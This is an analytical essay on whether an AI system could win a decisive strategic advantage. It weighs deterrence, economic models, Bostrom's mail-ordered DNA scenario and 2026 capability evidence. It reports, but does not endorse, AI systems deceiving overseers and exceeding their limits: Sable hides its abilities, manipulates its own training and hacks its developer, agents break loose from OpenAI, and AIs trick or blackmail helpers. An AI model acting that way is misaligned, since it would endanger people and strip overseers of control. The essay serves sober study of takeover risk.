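In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *the free world must prevail*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness, that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Two papers published in the following months question whether being first would be enough.

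*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) imagines AI progress as a series of capability levels. There may be no level that gives its owner power over everyone below it, although people who want their country to race seem to assume there is. Very advanced AI might easily defeat a country that has today's systems, yet fail against one that is a single level behind. The leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. If companies climbed one level a month, that would require a 15-month lead, much longer than any current gap between the leading developers.

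The authors give several reasons why such a lead would be hard to get:

- Military strength may depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to mass-produce them soon.
- If each improvement costs more than the last, the leader slows down first. Followers can also train their models on the leader's outputs.
- AI companies cannot keep out a determined state. On a five-level scale of security, most people put them at level two or three, so a rival could steal the model itself.

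They accept that AI might discover more efficient ways to train its successors, in which case a lead could still grow quickly. A thief would also need the skill and computers to use a stolen model. If the leader improves its model every few weeks, the stolen copy will soon be out of date.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. It would have to improve military capability extremely rapidly, so that other states could not keep up or interfere. It would also have to take away a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

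The second condition is very demanding. If a surprise attack destroyed 99% of a country's 300 nuclear warheads, the remaining three could still destroy three cities. North Korea's economy is many hundreds of times smaller than the United States', but its nuclear weapons make attacking it extremely risky. A large general lead is therefore not enough. The attacker needs a specific way to avoid retaliation and must be confident it will work the first time.

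*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* breaks deterrence down into conditions, and an attacker has to make at least one of them fail. The victim's leaders must be alive and willing to order a response. Enough missiles must survive the attack. The response must then do damage that the attacker cares about, which the attacker's shelters or missile defenses might prevent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI could find hidden warheads and submarines by analyzing intelligence data, and that swarms of autonomous weapons could destroy command centers before anyone could react. Countries could respond by hiding their weapons better or by preparing to launch them sooner. Preparing to launch sooner would make an accidental war more likely, even if the AI could not do what they feared.

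Deterrence might also work differently if the attacker is an AI system. It has no population to protect, so the threat of losing cities may not deter it. But it needs computers and electricity, and a nuclear exchange would destroy much of both unless the system had secured its own supply beforehand.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear-armed state might preemptively attack an opponent's data centers and chip factories if it believed the opponent was about to make deterrence useless. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. They see three cases in which a country could race without a serious risk of such an attack: its opponents don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves.

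A state project that needs enormous data centers would be hard to keep secret. Secrecy might be easier for an AI system that was hiding its abilities from its developers, because foreign governments would see only an ordinary company with an ordinary product. The threat of a preemptive strike therefore restrains states more than it restrains an AI system acting in secret. But such a system would be vulnerable if anyone noticed, because it could not yet defend the computers it was running on.

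### When do early leads last?

A leader might also win slowly, by becoming so rich that nobody can compete. Sytsma (2026) models this possibility in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that keeps growing because of feedback within the economy, until the follower has no practical way to catch up.

His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. One is the gap in the quality of their AI, T. Another is the gap in how widely they use it, D. Leaving out hardware limits and the initial head start, the two gaps change as follows:

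dT/dt = a·T + b·D

dD/dt = c·T + d·D

Here b is how much a country's AI improves with use, and c is how much its use spreads as it improves. d is always negative, because differences in use tend to shrink as the follower catches up. If rivals can copy the technology, a is negative too, and the lead keeps growing only if b·c is greater than a·d.

In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1. The gap closes because b·c (0.005) is smaller than a·d (0.0625). In another, a and d are −0.2 and b and c are both 0.9. The gap widens even though rivals copy quickly, because b·c (0.81) is larger than a·d (0.04). If better AI speeds up AI research so much that a is positive, the gap always widens. Hardware can also sustain a lead, because a rich country can spend its extra income on data centers that the follower can't afford.

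Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows how often the leader reached at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years.

| Head start | Investment responds quickly | Investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

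In every row, the economies were on course to converge in 20% to 24% of runs. A longer head start therefore made little difference to whether the lead lasted, but it made an extreme outcome more likely.

These percentages depend on the range of values chosen for a, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew a evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which made it positive in about five-eighths of all runs. A positive a means that AI progress is self-reinforcing, and a was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Someone who thought self-reinforcing progress unlikely would choose a different range and get far fewer extreme outcomes. The simulations do show that a three-month head start can be enough if progress is self-reinforcing, and that a two-year lead can disappear if it isn't.

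He also tested what the follower could do after the leader's income had reached five times its own. When AI progress was self-reinforcing, even a strong set of measures to restrict the leader's technology and hardware prevented a 100-fold gap in only 12% of cases. Intervention worked better when the lead came from investment and wider use. Earlier intervention also worked better.

The model leaves out war, and it assumes that AI can replace human labor completely and that the AI's owners can control it. A country with 100 times its rival's income could not automatically disarm that rival. But the income would pay for a long search for ways to do so, and the rival would find it harder every year to keep its nuclear forces safe.

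### Defenders with AI, and AI systems that cooperate

These comparisons of overall capability leave out an advantage that defenders have. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, points out that rivals only need a way to stop the leader from dominating the world, which usually takes less time to develop than the ability to dominate it. Rivals may also have time to respond between a discovery and its use. For example, scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until 1945.

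AI can help defenders. Current models find software flaws faster than people can, as Parekh notes, and a company can use these models to repair its own systems before someone breaks in. But not every defender benefits equally. An attacker can use a new model as soon as it has one, while a hospital that updates its software once a year will stay vulnerable for months. The gap between attackers and defenders could be wider in biology, since releasing a disease may take one person, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes thousands.

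It also matters whether the defenders' AI is on their side. If most defenders rely on models from two or three companies, an attacking system may face closely related models or even copies of itself. Wu suggests that competing AI systems may come to resemble each other because developers and markets select for some of the same traits, including a tendency to avoid being switched off. In the worst case he describes, the AI systems rule the world among themselves, using people as slaves at first and later having no use for them.

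Wu still thinks that humanity would be safer with several powerful AI systems than with one. If one of them tried to exterminate people, another might intervene because it expected the first to gain more from human extinction than it would itself. This depends on the systems staying rivals, and they might do better by making a deal with each other.

Suppose two equally strong AI systems could fight over the world's resources, and the war would destroy a third of those resources. Each system has an even chance of winning what is left, so on average it can expect a third of the original total. If they divide everything peacefully, each gets half. Both would prefer the agreement if each could trust the other to keep it. Humans would then lose the protection that the rivalry gave them, even though neither system had become stronger.

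AI systems might find it easier to trust each other if they could inspect each other's code or were copies with the same goals. Trust would be harder if they had different developers and good reasons to lie. People could also offer AI systems deals, since people control the power stations and chip factories that every AI system depends on. A system that expected to lose out to a stronger AI might have good reason to accept.

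## Could internet access and one human helper be enough?

People who control power stations and chip factories have leverage over an AI system only until it can build its own. The best-known argument that a system could do this from a very small start is a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Bostrom retells on page 98 of *Superintelligence* as the mail-ordered DNA scenario. In the story, an AI with an internet connection finds one person to help it.

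### The mail-ordered DNA scenario

The system's goal is to build molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, including copies of itself. It starts with proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells.

| Step | What happens | Ability required, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system learns enough about how proteins fold to design ones that work together | Superhuman technology research |
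| 2 | It emails the designs to laboratories that make biological molecules to order | Human-level |
| 3 | It pays, tricks or blackmails someone into receiving the products and mixing them | Human-level |
| 4 | The proteins assemble themselves into a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions from outside | Nothing beyond the design work in step 1 |
| 5 | The crude machine builds a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology | Superhuman technology research |

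The system therefore needs only one of the six superpowers, technology research. Bostrom rates the persuasion as human-level because people talk strangers on the internet into following simple instructions every day, and the planning as human-level because a human thought of the plan. A system that started offline would first have to get a connection, as in the four-phase story.

Yudkowsky imagined that all this might take about a week once the system understood proteins well enough. He assumed a mind running a million times faster than a human one, so a week would give it about 19,000 years of thinking time.

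Bostrom mentions several trends that could make a takeover easier, such as cloud computing, drones, automated laboratories and electronic payments. But he doubts any of them matters much, because a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands" (p. 99). It would still need some way to act on the physical world. He thinks one willing accomplice would probably be enough to complete the covert preparation phase, after which the system would make its own machinery.

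Internet access and one human helper could plausibly be enough only if the machinery they build can copy itself. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes tiny factories that double in number every hour. If a machine weighing a trillionth of a gram did that and never ran out of material, its descendants would weigh more than a tonne after 60 hours. Starting with a hundred times as much would save less than seven hours, so the number of helpers would hardly matter. Without self-copying, one helper could make only a small amount, and the system would need factories and staff to make more.

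*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts the more general idea that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom's evidence is that a fairly small improvement in brains gave humans enormous power over nature. Davis replies that much larger improvements earlier in evolution had no such effect. He asks whether a superintelligence might compare to a human as an elephant does to a mouse.

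Unlike an elephant, an AI system can start from everything people have published, and the comparison leaves out this important difference. But Davis is right that intelligence doesn't automatically turn into power. Someone who believes that one helper is enough has to show how the AI would gain power with that help.

### The argument as five premises

The mail-ordered DNA scenario works only if all of these are true:

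1. There is a possible technology that could turn a tiny start into overwhelming power.
2. An AI system can design it mostly from existing data.
3. Ordinary commercial services will do the physical work.
4. The system can recruit a helper.
5. Nobody intervenes in time.

Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would give the whole scenario only a 33% chance. The usual reply is that a superintelligence could try another plan if this one failed. If it had ten unrelated plans, each with a 33% chance, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. But the plans would probably be related. If the second premise is false because inventions take years of laboratory work, most other plans that rely on a new invention will fail for the same reason.

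There is a good case for the first premise. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* points out that algae are already solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimeter wide and can double in number in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and build whatever protein they describe. Engineers have often done better than evolution, which can only make small changes that are useful at every step. For instance, aircraft can carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds.

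The supplement also draws on *Nanosystems* (1992), in which Eric Drexler worked out the physics of machines built by putting individual atoms in place. Yudkowsky and Soares caution that a technology can be possible in principle even if early smarter-than-human systems can't build it. Their "best guess" is that a superintelligence could, because the problem seems to mostly require thinking.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has tried to find out how hard this would be. Epoch AI accepts that fast-growing organisms prove physical things can double very quickly, but considers them weak evidence about what AI could build. It suggests defining one technology precisely, stating assumptions about the number, speed and equipment of the AI workers, and estimating how long they would take. It could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's study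 of energy production, which found that a solar power system built by abundant robot labor could double within weeks.

Epoch AI defends this approach with cases in which engineers reasoned correctly about a technology long before it existed. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. His calculation was right, but engineers still had to build engines and watch them fail. So the first premise could well be true while the second is false.

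### What progress on proteins has supplied

In 2014 nobody could reliably predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international test about as accurately as laboratory measurements. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, cites protein structure prediction as a task on which AI spent little or no time at the level of top human professionals before passing them. Scientists have also become much better at designing new proteins. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the other half.

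This is real progress toward step 1, and a skeptic in 2014 might not have expected it so soon. But predicting the shape of a known sequence is different from finding a sequence that does a particular job. Designers can now make proteins that stick to a chosen target or fit together into simple structures, though they often have to test many candidates to find a few that work. They haven't produced a set of proteins that assembles into a general-purpose, computer-controlled factory.

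AlphaFold is also mixed evidence for the second premise. It used existing data to find answers that people had failed to find, as the premise requires. But that data included about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out through decades of experiments. No such collection exists for the kind of molecular factories Drexler described, because nobody has built any.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

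Critics of the second premise say that a new technology needs slow physical trials, however clever its designer is. In a discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI, one participant gave the example of a new rocket. A million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could clearly do the reasoning, but the participant counted physical experiments, or "perspiration", as separate work. Proteins pose the same problem because they can behave well in a simulation but clump together uselessly when made.

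Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but picking out the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. Research works in a similar way:

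total time = (thinking time / speed-up) + experiment time

Suppose a technology would take human scientists 20 years, 10 spent thinking and 10 waiting for experiments. A system that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about nine hours, but the experiments would still take 10 years. Thinking a million times faster would save less than nine more hours.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply is that a better thinker also needs less time for experiments. It might notice that old observations already contain the answer, or come up with a quicker test. It could run many unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several experiments into one and do the extra work of separating the results. If it still couldn't settle a question, it could build a device that would work whichever answer was right.

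Good scientists do all of these things, so the reply is reasonable, but it is hard to know how much experiment time they would save. If the system avoided 90% of the experiment time in the example above, it would still need a year. To finish in Yudkowsky's week, it would have to avoid 99.8%.

The supplement's examples don't show savings anywhere near that large:

- The Human Genome Project finished two years early, in 13 years instead of 15. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods and equipment, but they had spent years developing those improvements.
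- General relativity waited eight years for a test on new data, and this did not hold up physics, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Einstein was looking for one simple law, whereas the designer of a protein factory has to get thousands of details right.
- Engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. That is easy when there are two possibilities. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations of answers.
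- Space probes are so expensive that engineers try very hard to get them right the first time. They often failed anyway: the first six flights of NASA's Ranger program, which was meant to photograph the moon up close, were all unsuccessful.

These are all examples of human thinking, and a superintelligence might do far better. It would also have centuries of subjective time to prepare each experiment. But this is a guess about an untested kind of mind, and how much development time it would save matters. A technology that takes a year to develop could still give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, though it would be much harder to develop in secret with one helper.

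### Services, helpers and time to intervene

If step 1 produced a complete and correct design, the third premise would be fairly easy to believe. Bostrom notes that in 2014 many laboratories already made biological molecules to order and delivered them in as little as three days. The premise becomes harder to believe with each round of testing the design needs, because these laboratories sell standard products and don't offer to run unexplained research programs for customers they have never met. They can also refuse an order that looks dangerous. The system could rent or build its own laboratory, but then it would need money, equipment, space and trained staff.

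The number of experiments matters for the fourth premise too. Finding someone to mix the contents of a few tubes is the easiest part of the plan. A system that wrote to 10,000 people would get ten helpers even if only one person in a thousand agreed. In the same discussion on Understanding AI, a participant argued that an AI could surely get money, then pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. This seems right, since many people do odd jobs for clients they never meet. But a helper who must repeat delicate laboratory work for months needs skill and patience, and is more likely to ask questions.

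Bostrom puts a condition on the fifth premise. His general conclusion is that a superintelligence would reshape the world to suit its goals, "at least in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures that people have arranged in advance (p. 99). The leading AI companies are now so close in capability that a system might well have peers. Those peers might not notice a few unremarkable parcels, but a year of unexplained orders and payments would give them much more to find.

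Of the five premises, the first is probably true, and the fourth is nearly certain if the job is simple. The second is the most doubtful, and if it is false, the third, fourth and fifth become less likely. Internet access and one human helper might be enough for a system that could design a working self-copying machine with almost no experiments. So far there is no good evidence that any system could do that.

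### The scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rest their case on a scenario like this. Part 2 of their 2025 book tells the story of Sable, an AI trained by a fictional company called Galvanic. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* explains that they chose a takeover that doesn't require the AI to have general-purpose, atom-by-atom manufacturing. They think a superintelligence would probably develop something at least as powerful, but that humanity would lose even if no such technology existed.

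They also made Sable less capable at the start than Bostrom's superintelligence. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defense of the book against one of its reviewers, notes that the scenario deliberately uses AIs that can't improve themselves much at first. It argues that a slow rise in capabilities would most likely still end in catastrophe, so the case doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

But Sable starts with far more than an internet connection. In the book passages quoted in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it runs for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the specialized chips used for AI. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $6 billion. Sable also has a long-term memory and gets better at thinking the more machines it runs on at once. In those sixteen hours it has more than a trillion thoughts, each a long list of numbers. If each thought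 were equivalent to one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

Galvanic gives Sable these computers to work on math problems. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but decides not to because the proof would attract attention. Instead, it solves a few other problems in a way that influences how Galvanic's next round of training changes it. Copies of Sable later break into Galvanic's systems and replace a smaller model the company is preparing with one Sable prefers. Sable also builds a version of itself that specializes in biomedicine.

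The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes a scenario in which an AI explores many ways to gain power, then creates and releases a contagious disease. By then it has used a frontier company's data center, tampered with the company's models and run many copies of itself.

This supports the claim that an AI could take over without first inventing nanotechnology if it starts inside a leading company, with a huge amount of computing power and many possible routes. That claim assumes more starting resources than Bostrom's, and it is easier to believe because it relies less on the second premise. But it is little help in judging whether a system that has escaped to an ordinary server, with only a network link and a helper, could do the same.

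AI in Context changed the story to make Sable more like today's language models. Its Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies instead of one unified mind. The channel argues that a more capable version of existing technology might be enough, without a breakthrough in how AI systems are built. This version removes some of the book's assumptions about Sable's mind, but running many copies still requires many computers.

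The AI company Mechanize objects to using a story. Its essay, which *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* quotes and answers, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. This is fair if someone treats Sable as proof that everyone will die. A story can still help identify the steps a takeover might involve, and people can then check whether real systems can take them. The technologies in the book's ending are harder to check. In the supplement page *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the exact technologies speculative and say they tried to guess what would be possible close to the limits of physics.

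By the book's first anniversary, there were more events to compare with its story. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published on September 16, 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that Anthropic's model Mythos reached nation-state-level hacking ability by March. They also recount that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and soon got onto the internet. By July, agents had hacked other companies and, in a similar incident involving Anthropic, manipulated people.

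These incidents make the fourth premise more convincing, because real systems have now manipulated people without permission. The agents started on the computers of leading AI companies, so their position was closer to Sable's than to that of a system with only an internet connection. They hacked, coordinated and persuaded, which is no evidence that an AI could design a molecular factory without years of experiments.

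They also bear on whether anyone would intervene in time. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI did not give even a partial public account until the end of July, more than two months after its agents first broke loose. A plan that took a week could have finished long before then, but one that needed a year of laboratory work could not have.

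## Which of the six abilities do AI systems have at the end of 2026?

No published test shows that a real AI system has any of the six superpowers yet, although most takeover stories give the AI one at the start or soon after. AI systems come closest in hacking and in persuasion in text conversations, where they now beat highly skilled people. The evidence is weakest for economic productivity and for strategizing against opponents.

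Most of the tests compare an AI system with a few experts or an older model. These comparisons fall far short of the civilization-wide standard Bostrom sets for intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity.

### Intelligence amplification

The best evidence that AI can speed up AI research is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

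METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

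The figure depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The choice of models also matters. The unreleased models rule out the reading that there was a single jump, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise no change of pace, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see that pattern.

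Outsiders cannot check all of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it admits that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 40% of total progress. By this count, Anthropic has not reached Bostrom's crossover, the point where the system supplies most of the effort that goes into improving it.

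Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, gets a much larger role for AI by looking at researchers' labor. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four while compute still adds one, algorithms would have to add three. Cotra assumes that algorithms now improve two to three times as fast as before.
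2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally and only labor increases, four times the labor gives twice the discoveries. An improvement of two to three times therefore needs four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of this, the labor needed to keep up the pace may be about ten times what it was.

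Cotra calls the result very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. A tenfold speed-up would mean that a researcher does ten days of work in one, and in that sense AI already does the equivalent of most of the labor.

But it does this work for people, who decide what to try. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make major advances in the core areas of model training without human help, but researchers had seen "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for such risks, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

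None of this amounts to the intelligence amplification superpower, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past. If OpenAI also doubled its pace, neither company would gain on the other. If six equally productive companies did all the world's AI research and one doubled its output, that company would do two-sevenths of the new total, or 29%. To produce more than the other five combined, it would have to become more than five times as productive while their output stayed the same.

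The trend is more worrying than the current level, because an ability that speeds up its own improvement could go from 29% to more than half fairly quickly. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Strategizing

There is no good public test of long-term planning against capable opponents. Forecasting tests are the nearest substitute, and Bostrom includes forecasting among the skills that make up strategizing.

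AI forecasters have almost caught up with professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points.

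The best people still slightly outperform the best individual bots. Professionals took the top four places on the summer leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind another test called ForecastBench, went further with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. It also says that language models have not equaled superforecasters in its work for clients,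 though it admits that the sample is small. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection about market prices is a good one.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the performance of ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had received with the questions. By August 11, the site had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 did worse than the price, so a program that copied the price would have beaten them. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that no forecaster had reliably beaten the price. An AI entry called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters came closest.

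A market price combines the judgments of people who are betting against each other. If a system can't forecast better than that price, betting on its forecasts would not be an easy way for it to turn a little money into a lot.

Forecasting tournaments also don't test most of what a strategist does. Somebody else writes the questions, and the answers usually don't depend on the forecaster. For example, a bot may correctly estimate a 30% chance that a bill will pass. A strategist who wants the bill to pass has to work out whose votes are available and what each person wants in return. The other side will notice and make offers of its own. The strategist may have to hide the plan, keep to it for months, and abandon it when it stops working.

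Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* observes that forecasters can only be measured against each other, since even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. Bostrom likewise measures strategizing against rivals, but these are much harder to bring into a test. For a system trying to take over, they would include governments and armed forces with large staffs and secret information. The present evidence supports the claim that AI systems roughly equal ten good forecasters, but there is almost no evidence of how they would do against those rivals.

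### Social manipulation

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic instead.

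| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 12.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and the researchers let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the first two experiments, no human persuader scored higher than the AI average.

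The AI systems won mostly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a good predictor of how far people's views moved, and a better one than the number of accurate claims. AI may therefore have a smaller advantage on the telephone or in a meeting, where people can't take in 300 words at a glance.

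AI also did better at persuading people to donate money. In the fourth experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the same charity for years.

The effects faded, so a system that needed lasting support would have to keep talking to its supporters. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither group's effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. An earlier paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation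 with GPT-4o remained after one month.

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part in a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, they told the chatbot to argue quietly against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally.

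After eight weeks, the hidden campaign had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation at the end of the study shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on the same question, the open conversation would have moved 21% of the vote and the hidden campaign about 1%, though the campaign's true effect could easily be zero.

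The chatbot in the hidden campaign had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned. But this explains only part of the weak result. Even among people who did get the message, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical conversation that mentioned the policy had 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open one. Some users also noticed the campaign, and on average those in it rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

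The result from Velez and colleagues makes it less likely that an AI system could secretly change a whole country's politics through everyday conversations, although they restrained their chatbot to avoid suspicion, and a company could train a model specifically for hidden persuasion. The result is less reassuring about a system that needs only a few helpers, because that system can talk to them openly about the job and lie about its purpose.

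Bostrom measures social manipulation against the people the system wants to influence, so the most relevant figure is the share of opponents it wins over. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the people who disagreed with a policy supported it after talking to an AI system for about 14 minutes. Human persuaders won over 24% to 34%. But these people had little to lose by changing their answer. An engineer who could lose her job for giving a system network access has more reason to refuse, and she can ask a colleague first. Current systems are better persuaders than almost anyone in a text conversation, but it is unknown how often they could persuade such an engineer.

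### Hacking

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability is fairly close to Bostrom's standard for hacking. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit severe, previously unknown flaws in real software on its own. It also qualifies if it can carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets without human help (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*, 2026).

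OpenAI's Astra model reached this level within a month of the company's first warning. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical capabilities and was pausing some work. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that the model might meet the threshold. By September 2 the company had decided that it did, according to *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026). A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Kovacs says the designation requires a model to succeed across many well-defended systems.

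This conclusion is more credible because OpenAI had a commercial reason not to reach it. It doesn't mean that Astra can break into everything. The controls of a nuclear submarine, for example, are well defended, as a bank's website is, but they are also not connected to the internet.

Astra also has at least one rival, Anthropic's Mythos, and neither model has the hacking superpower if defenders get equally good tools in time.

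In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that AI-assisted attacks had become faster but were not novel. Faster attacks can succeed even when defenders know how to stop them, because defenders need time to install repairs. Suppose a hospital takes 14 days to install a repair once a flaw becomes public. If AI cuts the time attackers need to work out how to exploit the flaw from 20 days to two, the hospital goes from being safe to being exposed for 12 days.

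The finding covers what attackers were doing, and most of them probably did not have the strongest models, so it is consistent with OpenAI's assessment of Astra. The best systems can probably defeat most of the world's defenders, who are slow and short of staff. It is much less clear whether these systems can defeat defenders with equally good AI.

### Technology research

AI has made its most impressive advances in mathematics. In June 2026, the best AI model scored only six out of ten on First Proof, a set of new problems with no available solutions to copy. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the models did not match top mathematicians. By November, researchers had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which the fictional Sable deliberately left alone.

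Proving a theorem requires no laboratory work or manufacturing, and a computer can check the proof. A system that thinks a thousand times faster can therefore finish almost a thousand times sooner.

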